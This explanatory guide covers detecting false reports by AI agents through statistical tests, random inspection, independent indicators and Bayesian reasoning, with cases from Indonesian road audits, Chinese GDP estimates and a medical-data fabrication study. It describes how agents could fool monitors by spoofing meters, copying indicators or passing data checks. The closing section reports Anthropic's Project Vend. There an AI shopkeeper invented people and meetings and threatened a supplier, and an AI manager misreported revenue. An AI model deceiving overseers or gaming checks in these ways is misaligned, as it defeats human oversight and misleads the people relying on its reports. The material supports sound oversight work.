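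(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 2.1%

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 or 20 orders under the limit. An overseer who investigates whenever there are 15 or more will therefore wrongly suspect an honest agent in about one month out of fifty. Over three years, an honest agent has a better than even chance of at least one false alarm. If the agent shifts half of the slightly late orders to just under the limit, the overseer will catch it in about 62% of months.

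Suppose one monthly report in ten is doctored in this way. Among 1,000 reports, the test would flag about 62 of the 100 doctored ones and 19 of the 900 honest ones. About three in four flagged reports would therefore be doctored, compared with one in ten reports chosen at random. The test would miss the other 38 or so doctored reports.

The test assumes that nobody can control the outcome precisely. It doesn't work for purchases if the agent needs approval to spend over $10,000, because an honest buyer may well choose a machine that costs $9,900. Chinese cities could shut factories when pollution was close to the limit, which would produce more days somewhat below it without any faked data. Ghanem and Zhang argue that this wouldn't produce a sharp break exactly at the limit, because no city can control its air that precisely. They also tested the pollutant concentrations rather than the index,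 since the index formula can create breaks in honest data.

A test for a break in the distribution of readings would miss a city that subtracts the same amount from every reading, because the whole distribution would shift without a break. When the test does flag a city, it doesn't show how much of the city's report is false. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, estimated that Beijing had manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of its reported blue-sky days, depending on the year.

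### Numbers that are too smooth

Real measurements vary. *Can I trust this paper?* (2025) notes that people who adjust data to fit a hypothesis tend to remove the outliers, which leaves too little variation.

If the heat pump factory's daily output had a standard deviation of 30 pumps on days when someone counted the pumps, the overseer could investigate whenever twelve days of the agent's reports have a standard deviation below 19. If output is normally distributed and independent from day to day, the false alarm rate is a little under 5%. The test is invalid if the agent reports averages, which vary less than single-day counts, or if the factory has become steadier, for example because a new machine jams less often.

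Numbers can also agree with one another too well. In *The Novelty Horizon H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) had a language model write programs that generated data for an electrical experiment, then compared the data with real measurements. The generated voltages, currents and resistances fitted Ohm's law to within a computer's rounding error. The real measurements typically deviated from it by about 0.006 ohms, because each instrument makes its own errors. Someone faking data can easily avoid such a close fit by adding random noise.

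### Can language models invent numbers that pass?

The best evidence on how well checks catch data invented by a model comes from medicine. *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve datasets that GPT-4o had invented for fictional studies of eye treatments. They failed 103 of 304 checks, or 33.9%. Some patients had names that didn't match their gender, some first visits fell on weekends, and last digits repeated too often. The researchers then gave a customised version of the model detailed instructions for avoiding such mistakes. Its twelve datasets failed only 4.6% of the checks, and four of them passed as authentic. The experiment was done in November 2024, so current models can probably do at least as well.

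First-digit tests may be particularly unsuitable for language models, which learn from text whose numbers follow Benford's law. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers used all ten digits equally often, and the models used small digits too often. In the wrong answers from one model, Mistral-7B, the first incorrect digits closely followed Benford's law. These results only suggest that invented amounts might pass a first-digit test, because the first incorrect digit wasn't always the first in the number and the models named in the study were small. But the results undermine the assumption that whoever invents numbers will use the digits too evenly.

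Some older checks use arithmetic instead. The GRIM test, for example, checks whether a reported average is possible. If 20 people give whole-number ratings, the average has to be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.48 must be wrong. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) points out that such tools were not designed for papers that a language model wrote entirely, including the tables. An agent that invents the 20 ratings and calculates their average correctly will pass the GRIM test.

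None of these tests reliably catches an agent that reports a genuine number in the wrong place, the source of most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced. Checking where a number came from is often better. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes Earth science agents that filled in missing climate data with random numbers when a download failed. A program now scans the agents' code for such substitutions and stops the work if it finds one. In another case, 7 of the 21 references an agent cited had never appeared in its search results, so the system now compares every reference with the sources the agent retrieved.

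Asking for the underlying data also takes little effort. *Can I trust this paper?* describes how the journal editor Tsuyoshi Miyakawa asked for the data behind 41 manuscripts that looked suspiciously good. The authors immediately withdrew 21, and the journal rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient or didn't match the results. An overseer checking an AI agent's results should ask for records held by someone other than the agent.

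### Random inspection

A random inspection doesn't depend on how the agent made up its claim. If a share d of all claims is false and the overseer inspects n of them at random, the *detection probability*, meaning the chance of finding at least one false claim, is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

The formula follows from the probability that every inspected claim is true. If 5% of claims are false, a randomly chosen claim is true with probability 0.95, and 59 such claims are all true with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Inspecting 59 claims therefore gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false claim.

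| Share of claims that are false | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When the share d of false claims is small, the overseer needs to inspect about 3/d claims. This number hardly depends on the total number of claims, so 59 inspections are about as informative for a million claims as for ten thousand. When there are few claims, somewhat fewer inspections are enough. For example, if exactly 5 of 100 claims are false, the overseer needs to inspect 45.

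The formula is correct only if inspectors recognise every false claim they inspect. If they miss one in five, d has to be multiplied by 0.8, and the overseer needs 74 inspections instead of 59. The claims to inspect also have to be chosen at random. If inspectors visit only the warehouses near their office, they will learn little about the distant ones.

Finding one false claim takes far fewer inspections than finding all of them. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, 59 inspections will find about three. If the inspections find no false claims, the overseer can conclude that the false share is probably below 5%, but not that every claim is true.

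### When false claims are rare but costly

Suppose only one of 1,000 claims is false, but it will cost the overseer $1 million. Inspecting 59 claims at random gives about a 6% chance of finding it, and even inspecting 500 would miss it half the time.

The overseer should therefore also consider what is at stake. An inspection is worth its price if

chance that the claim is false × loss it would prevent > cost of inspecting

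If an inspection costs $200, it isn't worth checking a $1,000 claim that has a 5% chance of being false, because the expected saving is only $50. But it is worth checking a $1 million claim that has a 0.1% chance of being false, because the expected saving is $1,000. Small claims still need some random checks, as with the fake $100 receipts. Those checks also show roughly how many small claims are false.

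Auditors sometimes combine the two considerations by drawing random dollars instead of random claims. If the 1,000 claims add up to $10 million, the overseer picks 59 of those dollars at random and inspects the claims they belong to. A false claim for $1 million contains a tenth of the dollars, so the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.9⁵⁹, or 99.8%. This method doesn't help if a claim's stated value is a poor guide to the harm it could do if false, as with a $50 safety valve whose failure could burn down the factory. The overseer should list such claims separately and check all of them.

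### Digging up roads in Indonesia

The prospect of inspection can also discourage false reports. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested this in 608 Javanese villages that were about to surface dirt roads with government money. A village normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. In randomly chosen areas, Olken told villages before construction started that auditors would definitely come.

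To measure how much money had disappeared, Olken sent separate engineers on unannounced visits. They dug ten 40-centimetre square holes at random places in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers and recent buyers about prices, and workers about wages. Some sand always blows off a lorry, so the team also built four short test roads with known amounts of material and measured the normal losses.

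Villages without a guaranteed audit couldn't account for 27.7% of their reported spending on the main items, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one. Estimates of the reduction range from about 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the method, and Olken puts it at about 8. Nearly all the missing money came from exaggerated quantities, and reported prices were about right. Quantities were probably easier to exaggerate because checking them requires digging, whereas anyone can look up the price of gravel.

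The engineers measured the roads before the final audits. Villages that had received a first audit did no better than villages still waiting for one, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors demanded.

Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the spending remained unexplained. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly paperwork problems, such as missing receipts, that rarely proved theft. The consequences of an audit also mattered, since Olken estimated that only about 6% of spending was missing in audited villages whose head faced an election within two years.

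Some officials may have switched to a form of favouritism that the auditors didn't check. Audits made the project head's relatives 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Olken cautions that officials may instead have hired relatives because they trusted them to do a good job.

Olken also tried to get villagers to monitor the spending by sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for it. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Villagers reduced the amount missing from wages, in which they had a personal interest, but not from materials. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that participation reduced missing spending in villages with no guaranteed audit. It had no such effect where an audit was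 guaranteed, perhaps because villagers left the job to the auditors.

### Cleaner air on monitoring days

The audits worked even though Olken announced them, but announcing an inspection can also make it ineffective. In the United States, many air monitors measured particles only every sixth day, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency published a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days.

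The air around these monitors was 1.6% dirtier on days when they were off. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the legal standard, and it disappeared after a monitor closed. Zou found no gap between the same two sets of dates around monitors that ran every day. Cities were also 10% more likely on monitoring days to issue a pollution warning, which asks residents to drive less. This suggests local governments helped produce the gap.

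Around monitors that ran every third day, the gap was less than 0.3% and could have been due to chance. More frequent measurement therefore seems to help, but a monitor cost about $21,000 a year if it ran every sixth day and $41,000 if it ran daily. Measuring on the same number of randomly chosen days would have been another solution, but the agency wanted to avoid the extra administration.

Announcing the audits did less harm in Indonesia because a village can't thicken a road just for the day of the audit. An overseer can announce an inspection of anything that is hard to change quickly, such as a building's foundations. Inspections of things that can be changed overnight, like the show fields of the Great Leap Forward, should be unannounced.

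### Paying for reported vaccinations

From 2000, GAVI, an international vaccine fund, paid poor countries $20 for each additional child they reported vaccinating. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Stephen Lim and colleagues, 2008) compared these reports with household surveys. The 51 countries that received the payments reported 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys implied 7.4 million (uncertainty range 5.7 to 9.2 million). GAVI had paid $290 million, whereas payments based on the surveys would have been about $150 million.

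According to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), 39 of the countries overstated their increase, six of them by a factor of four, and eight understated it. The university quotes Lim as saying that clinics may have kept poor records or felt pressure to meet targets. But the gaps tended to widen when the payments began, so poor record-keeping alone is unlikely to explain them.

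An overseer can remove the incentive to exaggerate by estimating from a random sample how much of the reported work was done, and paying for that amount. Suppose an agent earns money for each delivery and reports 1,000 deliveries, of which 700 took place. The overseer checks 100 at random, finds that about 70 are real, and pays for 70% of 1,000, or 700. If the agent reports 2,000 instead, only about 35 of the 100 will be real, and the overseer will pay for 35% of 2,000, again 700. On average, exaggerating gains the agent nothing, even without a penalty. For this to work, the agent has to submit the full list before the overseer draws the sample, and the overseer has to count any delivery that nobody can confirm as false.

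### Does deterrence work on an AI agent?

If a reporter gains G from a false claim that nobody catches and loses P if someone does, and the chance of being caught is q, lying pays on average if

(1 − q) × G > q × P

An overseer who inspects 59 of 1,000 claims has a 5.9% chance of catching any particular false claim, so the penalty has to be about sixteen times the gain to deter false claims.

It isn't obvious what P would be for an AI agent. Javanese officials knew about the audit in advance and cared what their neighbours would think. An AI agent owns nothing, so a fine wouldn't deter it. Many agents also start each task with no memory of the last one, so they can't learn from being caught unless someone changes their instructions or retrains them. Nobody appears to have run an experiment like Olken's on AI agents, so it is unknown whether the threat of inspection makes their reports more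 honest.

Retraining can work even if the agent fears nothing, because checking some reports during training and giving false ones a low score will tend to make false reports less common. The inequality still applies, with scores in place of money, and a developer can make the penalty as large as necessary. But if 5% of reports are false and the developer checks 5.9% of all reports, the penalty will apply to only about three reports in 1,000, which gives the agent little to learn from. The developer would do better to check most reports during training, using tasks with known outcomes, and save random inspection for real work. The agent may still learn to be honest only about the kinds of claim the developer checks, much as American cities cleaned their air on monitoring days.

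Reducing an agent's autonomy limits the damage it can do, even if the agent doesn't care about autonomy and its behaviour doesn't change. For example, if an overseer finds that an agent reported a delivery that never happened, they can require a person to approve its next hundred orders. The company that runs the agent then has to spend time and money on those approvals. Companies respond to fines and lost business, so conventional deterrence may work best on them.

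An overseer could test whether a warning reduces false reports by giving an agent 400 similar tasks, stating in a random half of them that someone will check the outcome, and then checking all 400. If 40 of the 200 reports without the warning are false, but only 20 of the 200 with it, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The overseer should then include in every task the same truthful warning that someone may check any report. If only some tasks included it, the agent could infer that nobody was checking the others.

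Inspecting AI agents is easier than inspecting villages in one respect. If a company runs fifty copies of one model on similar work, a false report from one copy is a reason to suspect the others, whereas one village official's dishonesty is little evidence about the official in the next village. The overseer can therefore spread 59 inspections over all fifty copies to estimate how reliable they are as a group, instead of inspecting each copy 59 times. When the company switches to a new model, the overseer should start counting again.

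## Combining indicators and deciding what a gap shows

Ten indicators may give an overseer far fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence, because indicators can share errors. Such *correlated error* makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. In a warm month, for example, the heat pump factory needs less heating, so its electricity and gas meters both read low even if it builds as many pumps as usual. An overseer who forgot about the weather would take the two low readings as independent evidence that production had fallen.

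Suppose n indicators each estimate output with an error variance of σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation r. The variance of the average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the indicators' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), averaging ten indicators cuts the error variance to a tenth of σ², the variance for a single indicator. If the correlation r between each pair of errors is 0.5, averaging ten leaves a variance of 0.55σ², which is worse than the 0.5σ² left by two independent indicators. Even averaging a thousand would not bring the variance below 0.5σ², because averaging never removes an error that all the indicators share.

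Adding a different kind of indicator therefore helps much more than adding another of the same kind. Adding ninety more indicators with r = 0.5 to the first ten would reduce the variance only from 0.55σ² to 0.505σ². Adding a single indicator whose error is unrelated to theirs, and giving it about a third of the weight, would reduce it to 0.35σ².

The overseer can estimate r by comparing the indicators' errors in months when someone counted the pumps. Twelve such months give only a rough estimate, so it also helps to ask who records each indicator and what else could affect it.

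### Merging many series into one

Economists often combine indicators with a factor model. As a conference paper by Camacho describes it, such a model treats each indicator as the sum of a part that reflects the general state of the economy and a part of its own:

indicator i = λᵢ × common factor + own part

Here λᵢ measures how strongly indicator i responds to the common factor. Nobody observes the factor directly, so the model estimates it from series that move together. If electricity use, freight and retail sales all drop in the same quarter, the estimated factor drops too. If only freight drops, perhaps because of a rail strike, the model attributes most of the change to the part specific to freight.

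The San Francisco Fed's *The China Cyclical Activity Tracker*, updated in June 2026, combines eight Chinese series: consumer sentiment, electricity production, exports, fixed-asset investment, new floor space, industrial production, rail freight and retail sales. The bank's economists calculate each series' growth over a year, subtract the slow-moving trend and divide by the series' usual variation, so that a volatile series doesn't dominate. They then use a technique called principal components to find the weighted average that captures as much of the variation in all eight as possible.

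The result is in standard deviations, not percentages. For the year to the end of 2025 it was −0.486, so activity grew about half a standard deviation more slowly than its trend. If one standard deviation were worth one percentage point of GDP growth, that would mean growth of about 4.5% if the trend were 5%, or about 2.5% if it were 3%. The tracker can't distinguish between the two, because the economists removed the trends at the start.

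A factor model also can't separate errors shared across series from real shared movements. If a statistics office smoothed all eight series in the same way, the smoothness would become part of the common factor.

### Trading partners' records

To get around this problem, Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel (2019), in *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?*, used the exports to China that its trading partners reported. When a German company sells a machine to China, for example, German customs officers record the export, and they have nothing to gain from making Chinese growth look steady. Fernald and colleagues built activity indices from many Chinese indicators and tested how closely each index followed the total of these exports. They preferred the combination of eight series that the tracker uses. They also found that Chinese statistics had broadly become more reliable.

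This check has its own errors, because imports depend on demand for foreign goods, not on the whole economy. The San Francisco Fed thinks it was probably more informative before about 2018, when trade disputes may have begun to disrupt it. Prices and stockpiles can also distort it. BOFIT's *China's GDP growth slows in second quarter* (2026) reports that the value of China's imports was 36% higher in June 2026 than a year earlier. But the volume of crude oil imports was 41% lower, because the Strait of Hormuz had closed and China could draw on its stocks. Neither number is a good guide to how fast the economy was growing.

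### How fast did China grow in 2025?

The official answer is 5.0%, but careful checkers disagree about whether to believe it.

The most favourable assessment of China's official growth figures from outside the country comes from economists at the Federal Reserve Board. *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) finds that China's growth was among the least volatile of 109 economies by the end of the 2010s. The paper's factor model, which includes other countries' records of trade with China, suggests that growth fell by five percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then recovered by a similar amount, whereas the official figures show a smooth, gradual decline. Kerola (2018) recalculated growth using different price indices and also found a slump missing from the official figures, but dated it to 2015 and 2016.

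From 2020, however, the official figures followed Barcelona and colleagues' estimates closely, and both showed growth of around 5% in late 2024. The economists conclude that recent figures don't appear overstated. In their view, strong exports and manufacturing made up for weak consumption and a property bust in which sales fell by more than 70%.

BOFIT accepts the official value of GDP at current prices and questions only the adjustment for inflation. In the third quarter of 2025, GDP at current prices was 3.7% higher than a year earlier. China's statistics bureau reported real growth of 4.8%, which implies that prices had fallen by about 1%. BOFIT's *Official figures on track to meet China's GDP target* (2025) describes seven alternative estimates, which use two methods of measuring prices. One method implied almost unchanged prices and gave average growth of 3.5%, while the other implied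 that prices had fallen by nearly 2% and gave 5.7%. The average of all seven was a tenth of a percentage point below the official figure, because one method gave lower growth than the official figure and the other gave higher growth.

BOFIT's *In China, official 2025 GDP figure aligns with target* (2026) puts China's 2025 growth roughly one percentage point below the official 5.0%. None of the seven estimates could reveal an exaggeration of GDP at current prices, because they all use the official figure for it as their starting point.

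Capital Economics, a research firm, estimated that China's growth at the end of 2025 was almost two percentage points below the official rate. It describes its *China Activity Proxy* as created independently of official data. ForexLive's *This from Capital Economics on their analysis of China's most recent GDP* (2017) lists the proxy's inputs at the time as electricity, port cargo, floor space under construction, and passenger and freight traffic. Chinese government bodies also publish figures of this kind, so such a proxy is independent of official GDP but not of the Chinese government. The proxy's estimates aren't always lower than the official ones. In December 2016, it showed growth at least as fast as the official rate for the first time since 2011.

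The lowest estimate comes from Rhodium Group, another research firm. Rosen, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *China's Economy*, estimated growth of 2.5% to 3.0% by adding up the contributions of different kinds of spending:

| Contribution to growth in 2025 (percentage points) | Official, first three quarters | Rhodium Group, full year |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Investment | 0.9 | −1.2 to −0.7 |
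| Net exports | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Total | 5.2 | 2.5 to 3.0 |

About three quarters of the difference comes from investment. Official monthly data showed fixed-asset investment falling by 8% in the third quarter, yet the official GDP accounts showed investment adding to growth. The two series treat land sales, second-hand equipment and inventories differently, but Rosen and colleagues think these differences are unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy. They also doubt the monthly series, because it fell so fast. The main evidence against the GDP figure is therefore another official series, and the contradiction alone doesn't show which is wrong.

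When a similar contradiction appeared in 2026, BOFIT suggested that it arose partly because Chinese firms often build up inventories when demand is weak, and the GDP accounts count additions to inventories as investment.

Rosen and colleagues also argue that no economy has ever recorded 5% real growth during years of persistent deflation. This is a good reason for suspicion, but it isn't conclusive, because prices can also fall when factories produce more than people want to buy.

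In Yicai's *Can We Really Believe China's GDP Numbers?* (2025), the economist Mark Kruger tried to estimate China's growth without using official Chinese data. He combined 102 countries' records of imports from China, 94 countries' records of exports to China and a private survey of Chinese service companies. These data implied average growth of 5.7% from the start of 2024 to the middle of 2025, compared with the official 5.1%.

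But Kruger calibrated these data on official GDP from 2012 to 2023, and his method makes the average for those years equal to the official one. His estimates would therefore include any constant exaggeration in the official figures, but they could still reveal one that began recently. Rosen and colleagues date the current exaggeration to the property collapse that began in 2021, so Kruger's result is some evidence against their claim, though he relies heavily on trade, the strongest part of the economy.

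### Inputs and trends

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of inputs. According to People's Daily's *China's economy remains broadly stable in October* (2026), industrial output in October 2026 was up 4.8% on a year earlier and retail sales were up 0.4%, while fixed-asset investment was down 8.1%. An index weighted mostly towards factories will be close to official growth, while one weighted more towards shops and building sites will be far below it.

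Electricity and freight, two of Li Keqiang's three indicators, have also become less reliable measures of economic growth as services have expanded. Services contributed 66.1% of official growth in the first half of 2026, according to Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026), and CSIS's *Measurement Muddle* notes that they are harder to count than goods. Suppose industry and services each make up half of an economy, but industry uses five times as much electricity per dollar of output. If industry grows by 2% and services by 8%, the economy grows by 5% but its electricity use grows by only 3%. CaixaBank Research's *China's economic growth under the microscope* (2018) acknowledged that its own activity index might be below official GDP for this reason.

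The estimates also differ in what they take from official statistics:

| Estimate | Growth | What it takes from official Chinese statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona and colleagues | About 5% in late 2024 | The long-run trend of GDP, and many indicators |
| Kruger, in Yicai | 5.7% from early 2024 to mid-2025 | Average growth from 2012 to 2023 |
| BOFIT | About 4% in 2025 | GDP at current prices, and price indices |
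| Capital Economics | Almost two points below the official rate at the end of 2025 | Probably much of its activity data |
| Rosen and colleagues | 2.5% to 3.0% in 2025 | Retail sales, investment, budget and customs data |

The two estimates that support the official figures both take their long-run growth rate from official GDP, so they are weak evidence that the average growth rate is right, though they are good evidence that the figures now follow the economy's ups and downs. The three lower estimates use overlapping official data, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems.

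Later estimates have not settled the matter. The official growth rate for the first nine months of 2026 was 4.6% (Morningstar's *China's Economic Activity Remained Subdued in November*, 2026). BOFIT's alternative estimates were 3.2% for the first quarter and 3.1% for the second, and BOFIT's *Slight rise in China's official 3Q growth figure* (2026) put third-quarter growth more than a percentage point below the official 4.5%. However, the second-quarter estimates ranged from 1.2% to 4.7%, which includes the official 4.3%. Capital Economics estimated growth of around 3% in May. BOFIT's November forecast (2026) was about 4% for the year, higher than its alternative estimates, so its forecasters evidently don't rely on those estimates alone.

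China's economy probably grew more slowly in 2025 and 2026 than China reported, but these methods can't yet show whether the difference was 0.5 or 2.5 percentage points.

An overseer with conflicting indicators should recalculate the gap several times, changing one input or assumption each time. If the gap disappears when they leave out one indicator, they should find out what is wrong with that indicator before suspecting the agent. If the gap remains whichever indicator they leave out, and at least two indicators have unrelated errors, the gap is real evidence against the report.

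### From readings to a probability

Bayes' theorem shows how much the evidence should change the overseer's mind:

odds that the report is false = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting the reading if the report is false, divided by the chance of getting it if the report is true.

Suppose an agent reports that a factory made 10,000 heat pumps, but the factory's electricity meter reads low. Random inspections have found that 5% of reports from similar factories are false, so the odds that this report is false start at 1 to 19. A reading this low occurs with 60% of false reports and 10% of true ones, a likelihood ratio of 6. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 6 to 19, or a 24% chance that the report is false.

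The gas meter also reads low, which by itself would have a likelihood ratio of 6 too. The recycling firm has collected unusually little cardboard, which happens with 50% of false reports and 10% of true ones, a ratio of 5. If errors in the three indicators were independent, the combined ratio would be 6 × 6 × 5 = 180. The odds that the report is false would then be 180 to 19, or a 90% chance.

But warm weather lowers both meter readings. Suppose that, among reports with a low electricity reading, the gas reading is also low for 80% of the false reports and 60% of the true ones. A low gas reading then multiplies the odds that a report is false by only 80/60, or 1.33. The table shows what the overseer should expect among 1,000 reports, assuming that errors in the cardboard indicator are unrelated to errors in the meter readings.

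| Low readings | False and true reports, if errors are independent | Chance the report is false | False and true reports, if the meters share errors | Chance the report is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None checked yet | 50 and 950 | 5% | 50 and 950 | 5% |
| Electricity | 30 and 95 | 24% | 30 and 95 | 24% |
| Electricity and gas | 18 and 9.5 | 65% | 24 and 57 | 30% |
| Electricity, gas and cardboard | 9 and 0.95 | 90% | 12 and 5.7 | 68% |

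Normal readings are evidence too. If the cardboard reading had been normal, the chance of a false report would have fallen from 30% to 19%. An overseer who records only suspicious readings will therefore accuse too many honest agents.

The share of all reports that are false matters just as much. With the same three low readings and the same shared error, the chance that this report is false would be 29% if that share were 1%, and 91% if it were 20%. The overseer can remove some of the shared error by comparing the meter readings with those from earlier months that had similar weather.

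The overseer will find it harder to estimate how often a false report comes with a low reading, since it may have caught only a few false reports. Slow months can help, because when the factory really builds 8,000 pumps, the meters show what they would read if an agent built 8,000 and reported 10,000. This doesn't work if the agent spoofs the meters, so a normal reading is weaker evidence of honesty when it comes from a meter whose reading the agent can easily change.

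### Innocent explanations

A gap has many possible causes besides a false report, and the overseer should rule them out first:

| Explanation | Example at the factory | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Different dates | The electricity bill runs from 25 February to 24 March | Compare three months together |
| Different definitions | The agent counts pumps before the pressure test | Recount using the overseer's definition |
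| Stocks | Finished pumps are still in the store, so freight is low | Count the pumps in the store |
| Prices | Customers got a discount, so payments are low | Ask some customers what they paid |
| A new product or machine | A smaller model uses less steel | Weigh a few pumps |
| Work done elsewhere | A subcontractor built 1,500 of the pumps | Check the subcontractor's own records |
| An outside cause | Warm weather reduced heating | Look at a neighbouring factory's meters |
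| A faulty instrument | The meter sticks | Test it against another meter |

A gap can also come from errors of method. In early 2015 Capital Economics estimated that China's economy had grown by 5% to 6% over the previous year, while the official figure was 7%. According to The Irish Times' *Asia Briefing*, the firm attributed the difference to flaws in how statisticians adjusted for prices.

The overseer should list possible explanations for the gap before asking the agent about it. Volkswagen's employees supplied innocent explanations for more than a year, and a language model can write a plausible one in seconds. An explanation should count only if it predicts something else that the overseer can check. For example, if a subcontractor built 1,500 pumps, somebody must have supplied it with 1,500 compressors.

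If none of these explanations holds, the report is probably false, but the agent may still have made an honest mistake, such as copying February's total into March.

### Choosing a response

The overseer can make two kinds of mistake: acting against a true report and accepting a false one. Suppose a response costs H if the report is true and saves S if it is false. If p is the chance that the report is false, the response is worthwhile when

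p × S > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (H + S)

The following amounts are invented, but they show why a mild response needs less evidence than a severe one.

| Response | Cost if the report is true (H) | Saving if it is false (S) | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent for its records and an explanation | $50 | $450 | 10% |
| Remeasure by another method | $300 | $1,700 | 15% |
| Inspect the factory and phone its customers | $2,000 | $6,000 | 25% |
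| Withhold credit until the inspection is finished | $5,000 | $5,000 | 50% |
| Suspend the agent | $90,000 | $10,000 | 90% |

Inspecting the pumps costs much more than a simple count, because most of them have already left the factory and inspectors have to trace them.

If only the electricity reading is low, there is a 24% chance that the report is false, which justifies asking for an explanation and measuring again. If all three readings are low, the chance rises to 68%, which justifies an inspection and withholding credit but not suspending the agent. An overseer who treated the two meters as independent would have calculated just over 90% and shut down the factory, even though there was about a one in three chance that its report was honest.

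The overseer should recalculate the probability after each step, since a good answer or a second measurement may make the next step unnecessary. The overseer should also ask for the records before revealing which readings were low, so that the agent can't tailor its answer to them. Withholding credit means treating the claim as unverified, so the agent's operator isn't paid for it yet and a developer doesn't use it as a success in training. If the inspectors find the pumps, the overseer can restore the credit in full.

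Sometimes the overseer should suspend work before investigating further. Suppose the agent reports that it has tested the safety valves on a batch of pumps, and shipping untested valves would cause $3 million of harm. If stopping shipments costs $90,000, the overseer should stop them immediately whenever the chance of a false report exceeds about 3%, even if the agent is probably telling the truth.

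### Rewarding a small gap

Rewarding an agent for reports that agree with the indicators would make the indicators a target. The agent could narrow the gap by spoofing the meter or by changing its report to match. Suppose the factory builds 10,000 pumps but uses only 690 MWh because its machines have become more efficient. The old formula of 150 MWh plus 60 kWh per pump gives 9,000. The agent would lose its reward for honestly reporting 10,000 but could get it by reporting 9,000, a figure the overseer could already calculate from the meter reading.

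China's GDP statistics show how a target can remove information from a report. According to *What 31 provinces reveal about growth in China*, official real GDP figures stopped fluctuating after the government announced in 2012 that it aimed to double real GDP.

The overseer should therefore pay for output that random inspections confirm, and use the gap only to decide where else to look. A gap can also be suspiciously small. The electricity meter's normal error of 30 MWh equals 500 pumps, so an honest agent's reports should often differ from the meter's estimate by several hundred. If twelve reports in a row are within 100 pumps of the estimate, the agent is almost certainly copying the meter or controlling it.

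## Two worked cases: a shop and a laboratory run by AI

In the spring of 2025 an AI model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month under the name Claudius. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, the office's messaging system. It couldn't touch anything, so employees of Andon Labs, the AI safety company that ran the experiment with Anthropic, restocked the fridge and would inspect it for an hourly fee.

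Claudius made several false statements. It told customers to send money to a nonexistent account on Venmo, a payment service. It described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, and when an employee pointed out that nobody there had that name, it threatened to find another restocking service. It claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional home of the Simpsons, and promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place.

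Someone other than Claudius could check each statement. Venmo has records of which accounts exist, Andon Labs knows whom it employs, and the security team knows whom it has met. Claudius's own notes were not a reliable check because they included the invented meeting.

None of the false statements Anthropic describes exaggerated the shop's sales. The shop lost money, and its net value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

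*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025), the report on a second phase, describes newer models, better tools and an AI manager for Claudius. In one message, the manager reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, with "$12,287.25 remaining". The first two figures leave $12,350.80, a difference of $63.55. Finding out which figure was wrong requires the payment records.

After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but the manager also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Those cost the shop the whole price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. An overseer who tracked only discounts and free items would have thought that the shop had become stricter. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite the manager, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

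An agent can also pass on someone else's false report. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee told Claudius that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it without any evidence. It ended up announcing that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. Asking a few of the supposed voters would have prevented this.

### Checking a week's trading

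Suppose a similar shop starts the week with 300 items. The agent reports that it received 240 more for $600, sold 220 for $880 and has 320 left. These numbers and the costs below are invented.

| Check | Expected | Normal range | Weak point | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock count by someone the overseer sends | 320 items | 315–325 | Doesn't show whether missing items were stolen or never arrived | $20 |
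| Card processor's record of sales | $880 | $870–890 | Leaves out anyone who paid another way or didn't pay | $5 |
| Supplier's own statement | 240 items, $600 | 238–240 items | Shows what the supplier sent, which may not have arrived | $5 |
| Messages to 20 customers | All confirm the item and price | At least 18 of 20 | Customers who got a bargain may keep quiet | $30 |

The overseer should get the first three records directly and compare them, because different problems change different records:

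| What happened | Stock count | Card sales | Supplier's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report is true | 320 | $880 | 240 |
| The agent invented 20 sales | 340 | $800 | 240 |
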